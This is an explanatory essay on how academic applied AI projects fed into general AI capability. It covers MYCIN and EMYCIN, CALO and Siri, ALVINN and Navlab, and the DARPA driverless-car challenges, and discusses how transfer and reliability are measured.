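# How applied AI systems from academic research lead to general AI capability

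## Applied systems, general capability, and how one can lead to the other

An applied AI system does one practical job, such as steering a vehicle, transcribing speech or advising a doctor on an infection. Universities and non-profit institutes have built such systems for half a century, usually with public money. General-purpose systems can write, program, answer questions about pictures and, in some versions, move a robot. They are much newer, and companies built the best-known ones. How much the older work contributed to the newer matters to funders, who want to know what they get from funding a narrow project, and to forecasters, who use the record of one application to predict others.

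Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, for example, began research on computer-controlled vehicles in 1984 under a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In 1986 its engineers started work on a vehicle named Navlab 1. A successor, Navlab 5, steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and a small neural network called ALVINN did some of the steering in the Navlab series. None of these vans could write a letter, plan a week's work or operate a robot arm. How, if at all, does building one help somebody produce a system that can do these things?

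Navlab was an academic programme, meaning research done by a university or non-profit institute, usually with public money. The term applies regardless of how well the system works or how many things it can do.

### Breadth, skill and reliability

General capability is the ability to do many kinds of task, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The range of tasks also matters under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose under these guidelines, even if its developer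 used more computing power than the guidelines' threshold.

Dividing systems into only narrow and general is crude, though. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which rates systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces its definitions, in which performance is how a system compares with people on a given task and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the scale classes the Go program AlphaGo as a "Virtuoso" narrow system, meaning that it plays at the level of the top one per cent of skilled people and can do nothing else. The scale still has only two grades of breadth, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records an objection to this from the researchers Kasirzadeh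 and Gabriel, who prefer five. Their objection is reasonable, because a van that parks, reads signs and follows spoken directions is broader than one that only holds its lane, but is still far from general.

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and skill is how well it does them. It is easy to read too much into a high skill score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when the task is the whole goal. He argues that it fails when the system must handle situations its maker did not plan for, or when people want to use it for something else. His examples include fully self-driving cars.

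Even careful measures of breadth omit some abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and test models with tasks adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The test deliberately excludes motor skills, so a model that learned to operate a robot arm perfectly would earn nothing for its dexterity. Whether a driving project has contributed to "general AI" therefore depends partly on whose list of tasks one uses, and the field has no agreed list. Google researchers write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate.

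Reliability is how seldom a system fails at things it can normally do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate it from skill by measuring consistency. They run a program many times on each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A program that always solves five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 1, the maximum. A program that solves each of the ten tasks in half of its attempts also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is 0. Users can give the first program the five tasks it handles and do the rest themselves, but they can't safely use the second program unsupervised.

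Consistency is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues also include robustness to changing conditions, a system's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They also point out that a system of modest ability can be very reliable within its limits.

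A self-driving car that drives well on almost every trip may still be unfit for sale, while a chatbot with the same error rate may have millions of users. Someone who concludes that driving is "harder" than writing essays may be judging the car on reliability and the chatbot on skill.

### How such systems learn

Most of the learning systems in this history used a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. In a self-steering van, the network's input is the brightness values from a camera. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, and the last layer produces a steering angle.

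Training sets a network's weights. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and the later ones combine these into faces or objects. No engineer writes these features by hand. These features are also why a network trained for one task might be useful for another, since an edge looks much the same on a road and on a kitchen table.

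Developers train general-purpose models in stages. Pretraining, the broad first stage, uses billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular use. For example, a hospital might supply a large collection of X-ray images for this stage.

A system that acts needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from what the system currently senses. The van's network is a policy that takes in a picture and outputs a steering angle. Engineers can train a policy by imitation learning, in which it copies the recorded actions of a human driver, or by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions itself and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, rewarding answers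 that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automatic check.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems on the same test.

### Five channels

If the van contributed to a later system, something passed from one to the other. There are five candidates, and each is a channel:

- Trained weights. Developers start a new system from the network of an old one. Models trained to predict the structure of proteins, for instance, also serve to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them, as Bengio and colleagues note.
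- A method. Attention, a mechanism that lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, goes back to a 2014 paper on machine translation. It is now central to the transformer, the design of most leading general-purpose models.
- Data or a benchmark. Google photographed streets for its maps, and 73,000 images of single digits, cropped from the house numbers in those pictures, became a standard test of digit recognition. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, used them in experiments on learning to read handwritten digits.
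- People. Ernst Dickmanns, a pioneer of driverless cars at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, taught courses on "dynamic vision" at Caltech and MIT as a visiting professor.
- Money and hardware. Chipmakers designed graphics processors to draw images on screens, and the same kind of chip now trains general-purpose models.

Some of these examples come from outside universities, and one, the graphics processor, is not an AI system. They show how a channel works. Each claim that a driving or speech programme contributed to a general system through one of these channels needs its own evidence.

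The channels can support two different claims. The first is that the applied system itself becomes more general, as its builders extend it one task at a time until it does many things. This happened to a small extent with the protein models, since the same network, with some adaptation, was used for further tasks in biology. The second claim is only that the applied system supplies a part for later systems. One idea from the 2014 translation system was used in later networks, most of which were built by other people, but the translation system itself did not become a chatbot.

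The claim that an applied system can grow into general AI is easily confused with the claim that it can supply a part for general AI. If general AI would grow out of a driverless car, the team with the best car has a head start on everyone else. Supplying a part gives its originators no such advantage, because they publish the method and a rival with more computing power can use it to build a general system without ever having worked on cars. Even good evidence that a part was useful is therefore weak evidence that the applied system itself would have become general.

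### Evidence for a claimed pathway

Evidence that an applied system led to general AI capability can come from records showing that later work built on the system, a judgement of what would have happened without it, or a controlled experiment.

Researchers can trace a lineage through citations, reused code, downloaded weights, and the careers of former students. For attention, the trail from the transformer back to the translation paper is short and easy to follow. Such a trail is evidence that something was passed on, but not that it mattered, because researchers also cite work out of courtesy, or cite the first paper on an idea that several groups had at once. It also misses whatever people passed on in conversation.

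This is why the counterfactual judgement is necessary, though it is much less certain. Graphics processors would almost certainly exist even if no AI laboratory had ever bought one, because they had a market in computer graphics first. It is harder to say whether another group would have discovered attention within a year or two. Historians can't test this directly, so they have to consider whether other groups were close to the same idea, whether a substitute was available, and how long the field had been stuck. People who agree on what every document shows can still reach different answers.

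Researchers can remove much of the guesswork by training one system with a given ingredient and one without it, then comparing them. This works very well for weights and data, and fairly well for methods. It doesn't work for people or money, since a university can't educate the same students both with and without a project. A van project could therefore show no effect in every such experiment and still have mattered a great deal through its graduates.

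### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the change in performance on one task that comes from training on another. For a task A (driving, say) and a task B:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A and B) − (score on B after training on B alone)

Both systems must have the same training budget. A positive result means that A helped, and a negative one that it hurt.

Suppose a laboratory can train each system on 100,000 examples. A network trained on 100,000 photographs to judge which of two objects is nearer is right 70% of the time. When trained on 50,000 of those photographs and 50,000 driving scenes, it is right 76% of the time. Transfer is +6 points, because the network learned more about distance from the driving scenes than from the photographs they replaced. The laboratory then trains a network to correct grammar. It scores 80% with 100,000 sentences and 75% with 50,000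 sentences and 50,000 driving scenes, so transfer is −5 points.

Suppose the laboratory had kept all 100,000 sentences, added 100,000 driving scenes, and scored 81%, one point higher than with the sentences alone. Because the mixed system had twice as much training, it should be compared with a system trained on 200,000 grammar examples. If that system would have scored 84%, the effect of using driving scenes instead of more grammar examples is −3 points.

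Wang and colleagues similarly insist on using the same training procedure with and without the source data. They define the "negative transfer gap" as *R*(*L*(*S*, *T*)) − *R*(*L*(∅, *T*)), where *L* is the training procedure, *S* is the data from the source task, *T* is the data from the target task, ∅ means no source data, and *R* is the resulting error on the target. Since *R* measures error, a positive gap means harm, the reverse of the sign in the formula above. If one instead compared a system trained on both datasets with the best system anybody has trained on the target alone, the difference might come from a better algorithm rather than the source data.

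Learning one task can make a system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes tests with language models in which a prompt learned on one task became the starting point for another. Similar tasks tended to help each other, but moving from a task on text from Yahoo to one of judging whether one sentence follows from another cut accuracy from 78.67% to 73.33%. Transfer can also hurt when two tasks look similar. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) describes moving a controller for balancing an upright pendulum to a second pendulum that differed only in that the control pushed the opposite way. The system that started with the old controller needed more practice than one that started from scratch.

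The result also depends on how much data the target task already has. Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled examples of the target, the comparison system is little better than chance, so almost any source data will look helpful. With abundant examples, data from even a slightly different source can do harm. A robotics group with fifty recordings of an arm opening a drawer might therefore gain from driving footage that would slightly worsen a model trained on millions of drawer recordings.

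## MYCIN and CALO: two assistants meant to be widened

Two American programmes tried to turn an applied system into a more general one. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, and then reused it for other subjects. In the 2000s SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led work on an office assistant called CALO. DARPA wanted CALO to learn new tasks on the job.

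Medical specialists and programmers wrote MYCIN's knowledge by hand, as about 500 rules. It had no neural network and learned nothing from data. The project began in 1972. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) lists its funders as American health agencies and ARPA, an earlier name for DARPA. Most of the evidence about MYCIN comes from its builders, whose papers Buchanan and Shortliffe collected in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984).

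### How MYCIN reasoned

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule. If an organism from the patient's sample is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would support it. For example, one rule was to treat an organism if it was causing significant disease, so MYCIN looked for rules about significant disease. It found one that applied if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism was not a contaminant (a stray microbe that had got into the sample). It then looked for rules about contaminants, one of which depended on whether the laboratory had added penicillinase,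 an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the blood culture. No rule could settle that, so MYCIN asked the doctor. If the doctor didn't know, MYCIN ignored that rule and tried others.

A doctor who wondered why penicillinase mattered could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that had led to that one, and the doctor could continue this way back to the original goal.

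Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so every fact and rule in MYCIN had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a doctor is sure of an organism's stain and shape, but only 0.8 certain that it grows without oxygen. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor, 0.6. The rule then supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.48.

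Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them support it with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined certainty = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

For two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. A third rule with a strength of 0.5 would close half of what remains and bring the total to 0.9. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total never exceeds 1.

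The formula suits rules that rest on separate clues. If one rule depends on a fever and another on the shivering that came with it, MYCIN counts what is nearly a single clue twice, and 0.8 is too high. The designers first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book. Certainty factors nevertheless spread to many other rule-based programs. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on MYCIN, later set out their theoretical and practical limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. The paper recommends belief networks instead, which look similar but follow probability theory.

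### The blinded test

MYCIN at first covered only blood infections, and its builders then added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. An early evaluation on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the program, which could have biased them. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1979) reports a later evaluation in which the judges did not know.

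A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

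| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
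| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's treatments were rated acceptable most often, but only two more times out of 80 than the best specialist's. MYCIN tied with the doctors who had treated the patients on the number of cases in which most judges accepted the treatment. Those doctors had often given extra drugs to be safe. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

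The 65% also reflects disagreement among the judges. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the specialists, but they are good evidence that it performed at their level. MYCIN still depended on people to examine the patients and write the summaries.

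The builders had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but never did. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, records that they retired its medical knowledge in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared, because they had learned how hard it was to bring such a program into clinical use.

### EMYCIN: the program without the medicine

MYCIN's designers had kept the medical rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that finds and applies rules. If the separation was clean, someone should have been able to replace the medical rules with rules for another subject. William van Melle began testing this in 1974 with a 1975 Pontiac service manual. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how he wrote fifteen rules for finding faults in a car horn, and the engine ran them. He also found medical assumptions left in the engine, such as code that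 used "organism" to mean "cause". The program without its medical rules became EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN".

Researchers built several advisers with EMYCIN. PUFF interpreted tests of lung function, and CLOT diagnosed bleeding disorders. SACON advised engineers on setting up MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under load. MARC took about a year to master. Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that SACON's builders used the existing facilities for consultation, explanation and answering questions without significant reprogramming. EMYCIN's medical origins showed mainly in the wording of questions and advice.

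None of MYCIN's rules about infections helped in building SACON, which needed 170 new rules and about 140 new parameters, the items of information that the rules refer to. An expert on MARC spent about two months working out the task and the rules, and programming and testing them took about two more, for a total of roughly four hours per rule. Progress was fastest when a programmer "played EMYCIN", asking the expert for each fact in the order the engine would need it.

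CLOT took only about three days and one hour per rule. EMYCIN's editing tools had improved by then and could, for example, flag a new rule that duplicated an old one. But the comparison makes the tools look more effective than they were, because CLOT's 63 rules came from a third-year medical student, with no established specialist to correct them. CLOT started with no rules, even though its subject was medical, like MYCIN's.

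The engine was reusable because it only found rules, checked their conditions and combined their certainties, none of which depended on what the words in a rule meant. It treated *Bacteroides* and metal fatigue alike, as labels to match. For the same reason, the engine brought no competence to a new subject. A rule about *Bacteroides* is no help in analyzing an aircraft wing, whereas features in a neural network can carry over to a new task.

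In a demonstration in EMYCIN's manual, the user sets up a business adviser with a single rule, which recommends a large computer to any company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees. The user describes IBM as having a payroll problem and ten million employees, and the program recommends a large computer. The user then enters Stanford, with 10,000 employees and an inventory problem, and the program reports that it can't draw any conclusion, because nobody has written a rule about inventories.

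The rules also left out most of the understanding behind them. A specialist who writes a rule that a finding suggests a disease usually knows something about how the disease works. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that only this deeper knowledge, which the program lacks, can justify such rules. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN generally did not distinguish a cause (streptomycin can make a patient deaf) from a chance association in one hospital's records. A human expert can reason from causes when a case is new, but MYCIN could only apply other rules.

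Even the engine suited only certain problems. The same chapter recommends it for choosing answers from a list fixed in advance, using facts from a single point in time, in a subject narrow enough to write down. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. Engineers could reuse the engine for wings and bleeding disorders because they had picked problems of this form, unlike holding a conversation or steering a van.

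### CALO: an assistant that would learn

Bennett and Engelmore describe getting knowledge from experts into programs as a bottleneck. An assistant that learned by watching its user would avoid much of this work. In 2003 DARPA launched a programme with this aim, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). It funded CALO at SRI and a sister project, RADAR, which Carnegie Mellon led at first.

The fullest account of CALO, by Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, comes from insiders. Ron Brachman directed the DARPA office that ran such projects, David Gunning managed DARPA's work on PAL, and Murray Burke provided technical support for that work. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, wrote the passage about Siri. The account is good evidence of what the teams built and where parts of it ended up, but weaker evidence of how much the work mattered.

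DARPA wanted CALO to do the work of an executive assistant. Before a meeting, CALO collected the documents and emails its user would need. During the meeting, it could transcribe the discussion and track who had promised to do what. It could also suggest the next slide for a presentation and take over repetitive tasks. Some members of the project used it every day.

The work involved a large part of American academic AI. Cheyer counts more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities. DARPA's chart of PAL lists more than 100 university researchers and students and more than 20 research institutions, perhaps because DARPA counted different people. University groups worked separately on machine learning, reasoning, perception, language and dialogue. Integration teams chose the best results, modified them and combined them into one assistant. A third level of the programme adapted this assistant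 for military commanders.

Getting the parts to work together was harder than getting them to exchange messages. DARPA had run into this problem in the 1980s with the Pilot's Associate, a planned assistant for fighter pilots. One team, at Lockheed, built five expert systems and checked carefully that they could communicate. When the team first ran them together, each system followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The engineers had to add a shared description of the pilot's plans and goals so that all five systems worked towards them.

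Learning adds another difficulty because each learning module changes what the assistant stores. Suppose the email module learns that "J. Chen" and "Jing Chen" are one person, while the meeting module learns that they are two. Either conclusion may be reasonable, but an assistant that acts on both will send documents to the wrong people. Brachman and colleagues stress that the learning methods in such a system must keep its stored knowledge consistent. CALO's design included a shared knowledge base and a component for reconciling uncertain conclusions.

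DARPA tested the assembled system every year, and the teams had to pass for the work to continue. The test measured how much CALO's performance improved after a week of learning. This was a sensible choice because a program that didn't learn would fail, however good its hand-written knowledge. Brachman and colleagues say that working to pass these tests was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", but that it also led to new insights. They give no scores, so we can't tell from their account how well CALO learned.

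### What Siri took from CALO

The full CALO never became a product. Members of the project made lighter versions, including CALO Express for users of Microsoft Office and Active Ontologies, a toolkit for connecting the parts of an assistant. An ontology is a structured description of the things in some subject and how they relate. In an ontology of restaurant bookings, for example, a booking has a place, a time and a number of guests. In an active ontology, developers attach processing steps to these entries, so the description also runs as a program.

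As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI paid for a prototype assistant for the iPhone and then set up a company, Siri, Inc. Cheyer says the company built its technology on Active Ontologies. Siri came out as a free app, and a few weeks later Steve Jobs persuaded the founders to sell the company to Apple, which built Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

Siri therefore took from CALO a software framework, Cheyer himself, and experience in building an assistant. Brachman and colleagues don't list what was left out, but they write that the capabilities developed under DARPA went well beyond the commercial product. At launch, Apple's assistant had no equivalent of CALO's ability to understand meetings and learn from a user's working day, which was the core of the original aim. Developers have to fill in Siri's framework for each new subject, as they did with the one SACON took from MYCIN.

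The same thing had happened to Command Post of the Future, a DARPA system that passed to the Army. It began as a broad collection of planning, reasoning and speech components, but its builders dropped the heavier knowledge-based parts and cut it down to a tool for sharing maps and other displays.

Cheyer claims that today's personal assistants, including Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, would not exist without DARPA's sustained support. The path from CALO to Siri is well documented, but he offers no evidence that Amazon or Google used anything from CALO. They may have followed Siri's example or already been planning similar assistants. The newest assistants, such as ChatGPT, run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and don't need a developer to describe each subject first.

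### Two obstacles to widening

MYCIN and its descendants stayed narrow because people had to enter the knowledge. If SACON's rate of four hours per rule held everywhere, an adviser on a hundred subjects, each with 170 rules, would take 68,000 hours to build, and the hundredth subject would take as long as the first. Better tools could reduce the time needed to write each rule, but they couldn't make the rules for one subject useful in another.

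CALO's designers addressed this problem with learning, but they had to combine modules that different groups had built for different purposes. Five modules can conflict in ten pairs, and twenty modules in 190. With a common knowledge base, modules need fewer direct connections, but the entries must mean the same thing in every module. The evidence that integration was the decisive obstacle is weaker than the evidence about MYCIN's rules. Brachman and colleagues describe the work as arduous, but a research programme may also stop because its funding period ends, and a start-up has good commercial reasons to begin with something small. One project can't settle the wider dispute over whether engineers can ever reach general capability by adding modules.

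Both projects could be defended as having achieved what their funders paid for, and in MYCIN's case this is largely right. The researchers wanted to know whether simple rules were enough for expert-level advice in a field as complicated as medicine, and the blinded test indicated that they were. But they also wanted a program for use in hospitals and private practice, and didn't achieve that.

PAL trained students, supported research on combining logic with probability, and produced tools for the armed forces. Brachman and colleagues also credit it with making speech and gesture input ready for use, after Command Post of the Future had dropped them. These are real results for a defence research agency, even allowing for who reports them. But Brachman and colleagues also call the integration of sophisticated capabilities "the key to general intelligence" and present PAL as part of DARPA's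 pursuit of it. A toolkit and a popular phone assistant are modest results by that more ambitious standard.

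## Driverless cars, from university vans to robotaxis

The builders of MYCIN and CALO hoped to extend their systems to new subjects, while those who built driverless cars mostly wanted a car that could drive itself. Universities did most of the early work, starting in the 1980s, and about forty years later taxis were carrying paying passengers without a driver.

### Following a road by camera

In the 1980s a camera produced far more data than a computer in a van could process in time to steer, so Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich processed only a small part of each picture. Their software kept an estimate of the road's curve and the van's position on it. From this it predicted where the lane edges should appear in the next picture, and it searched for them only near those places. It then used any difference between the prediction and the picture to correct the estimate before predicting again.

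This worked surprisingly well on motorways. One of the group's early vehicles drove 20 km along an empty highway at up to 96 km/h (Becker, 2020, *A Brief History of Automated Driving*). The group then joined Prometheus, a publicly funded European project that ran from 1987 to 1994. At its final demonstration, near Paris, Dickmanns's car VAmP drove more than 1,000 km at up to 130 km/h, tracking as many as twelve other cars and passing slower ones. In 1995 the group travelled 1,758 km from Munich to Denmark and back, with the computer controlling steering and speed. The longest stretch the car drove itself was 158 km, so a human driver still had to be ready to take over.

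In 1984 DARPA began work on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled off-road machine, with Martin Marietta in charge and an initial budget of $10.6 million. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI*, the vehicle first crossed open country using its own sensors in August 1987. Over the next year it reached 5 km/h and completed about 75% of its test runs, which were several kilometres long and had only isolated obstacles. The main difficulty was processing images quickly and accurately. DARPA cancelled the funding in 1988, but Carnegie Mellon, one of the subcontractors, continued working on its Navlab vehicles.

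### ALVINN's network

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted a neural network to learn to steer without an engineer telling it what a road looks like. He described the first version of the network in *ALVINN: An Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network* (1988).

The network had three layers. The input layer had 1,217 units: 960 for a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 points, 256 for an 8-by-32 grid of distances from a laser range finder, and one that indicated whether the road in the previous picture was lighter or darker than its surroundings. All of these fed a middle layer of 29 units. The output layer had 45 units for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and one for the road's brightness. The network had about 36,600 connections in total, while large language models have billions.

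During training, the target output was a hill of activity across the 45 steering units, highest at the correct direction and lower on both sides. A network that favoured a neighbouring direction therefore still matched most of the target. This suits steering, where a slightly wrong angle is a much smaller mistake than one that takes the van off the road. When driving, the van steered towards the centre of the hill the network produced.

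Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, because collecting enough real ones under varied conditions would have taken too much driving. After 40 passes through them, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial pictures. It then steered Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking.

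Later versions used only the camera and learned by imitating a few minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau added shifted copies of the camera images so that the network also learned to steer back when it was off course. ALVINN eventually drove at highway speeds and once covered 90 miles. But even for steering, what it learned on one kind of road was of limited use on another. A network trained on a single-lane path did badly on a two-lane road, so Pomerleau trained a separate network for each type of road, though retraining was quick.

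RALPH, not ALVINN, steered Navlab 5 across America in 1995. It was a later program by Pomerleau and had no neural network. RALPH took the part of the picture showing the road ahead, removed the effect of perspective, and then tried straightening the picture using several possible curves. With the right curve, lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains all lined up as vertical stripes, so RALPH chose the curve that gave the sharpest stripes. It found the van's position in the lane by comparing the stripes with a stored pattern. RALPH steered for about 98% of the 2,850 miles, while the two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake.

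ALVINN's inventor chose a hand-designed method for the longest test, and such methods remained central to driverless cars for many years afterwards, so the path from ALVINN to the neural networks in today's cars was not direct.

### The DARPA challenges

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA decided that a race with a cash prize would bring in new people faster and more cheaply than ordinary contracts, and it held three such races.

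| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets at a closed air base in California |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | More than 90 |
| Teams in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Teams that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, 7.32 miles | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes | Carnegie Mellon's Boss |
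| First prize | $1 million, not awarded | $2 million | $2 million |

*DARPA's Impact on AI* gives different numbers of finishers for the 2005 race in different passages: four, five and six. Becker's figure of five is right, and the figure of four probably leaves out a truck that finished after the ten-hour limit.

The best vehicle in the first race, in 2004, failed within eight miles. In the second race, eighteen months later, 22 of the 23 finalists got farther than that. The Computer History Museum credits the improvement to better software for following roads and avoiding collisions, better radar and laser sensors, and good maps. The teams had also seen what went wrong in 2004 and had time between the races to test in the desert.

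Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, had lasers on its roof that measured the shape of the ground ahead. They could detect obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour. Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford estimated that winning would take about 35. A camera could see much farther, but a camera records only colours, and the colour of a desert track changes with the soil, the dust and the time of day. The team's solution, which they described in *Stanley: The Robot That Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2006), was to let the lasers teach the camera:

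1. The lasers found a patch of flat, drivable ground just ahead of the car.
2. The software worked out where that patch was in the camera picture. The pixels inside it were now examples of what drivable ground looked like at that moment.
3. It summarised their colours as a few clusters, each with an average colour and a spread.
4. It compared pixels farther away with these clusters. Ground with a similar colour counted as drivable, even though the lasers couldn't reach it.
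5. It repeated this as the car moved, so that new clusters gradually replaced old ones.

Suppose the nearby track has an average brightness of 120, with a typical spread of 10. A distant pixel with a brightness of 128 is less than one spread from the average, so it counts as track. A dark bush with a brightness of 60 is six spreads away, so it doesn't. If the car then drives onto pale gravel, the lasers detect that the gravel is flat, and its colour soon becomes one of the clusters without anyone having to label pictures.

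Stanley steered by its lasers and used the camera only to choose its speed. If the camera showed clear track well ahead, the car could go faster. Otherwise it slowed until the lasers were enough. Stanley had a clever way to get training data, but it did not retain what it learned for long. By the end of the race it had stored only the colour of the last few stretches of track, which would not help even another desert car much.

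Thrun attributes Stanley's victory to machine learning and extensive testing, but the race is weak evidence for the role of machine learning. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles finished only minutes later, and Becker reports that their team discovered twelve years afterwards that a broken filter had reduced one vehicle's engine power. With a working filter, that vehicle might have won, and people might now favour a different explanation for the result.

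The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added intersections, blocked roads, and traffic from human drivers and other robots. It produced the first traffic jam of driverless vehicles and the first collision between two of them, which was minor. Six teams finished, but the mock city had no pedestrians and the cars had to drive in it for only one day.

### From the races to Google and its rivals

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, was in the crowd when Stanley won. Thrun later worked on Street View, Google's collection of street photographs for its maps. In 2008 he encouraged a colleague, Anthony Levandowski, to modify a Toyota Prius to fetch pizza by itself. Levandowski had built a self-riding motorcycle for the DARPA races. The pizza car's success helped persuade Google's founders to back driverless cars, and they set the researchers tests such as driving 100,000 miles on public roads.

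Google's self-driving project began in 2009, and the company renamed it Waymo in 2016. Thrun writes that most of his early team were veterans of the Grand Challenge. They included Michael Montemerlo, who had led software development for Stanley, and Chris Urmson, who had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007.

The same people then founded or joined Google's competitors. Jesse Levinson, who had worked on Stanford's 2007 car as a student, co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox in 2014. Early in 2015 Uber hired about forty people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and started a truck company, Otto, which Uber bought that August. Urmson also left Google that August and co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. Two other members of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team left Google in 2016 to start companies. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, which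 had Ford's backing and closed in 2022, and Dave Ferguson co-founded Nuro, which began with small delivery vehicles.

This is unusually strong evidence that expertise spreads through people changing jobs, because the names, dates and employers are all on record. The evidence is strongest for founders and early leaders, since the companies later hired thousands of engineers from elsewhere. But it shows only that driverless-car expertise moved to other driverless-car companies.

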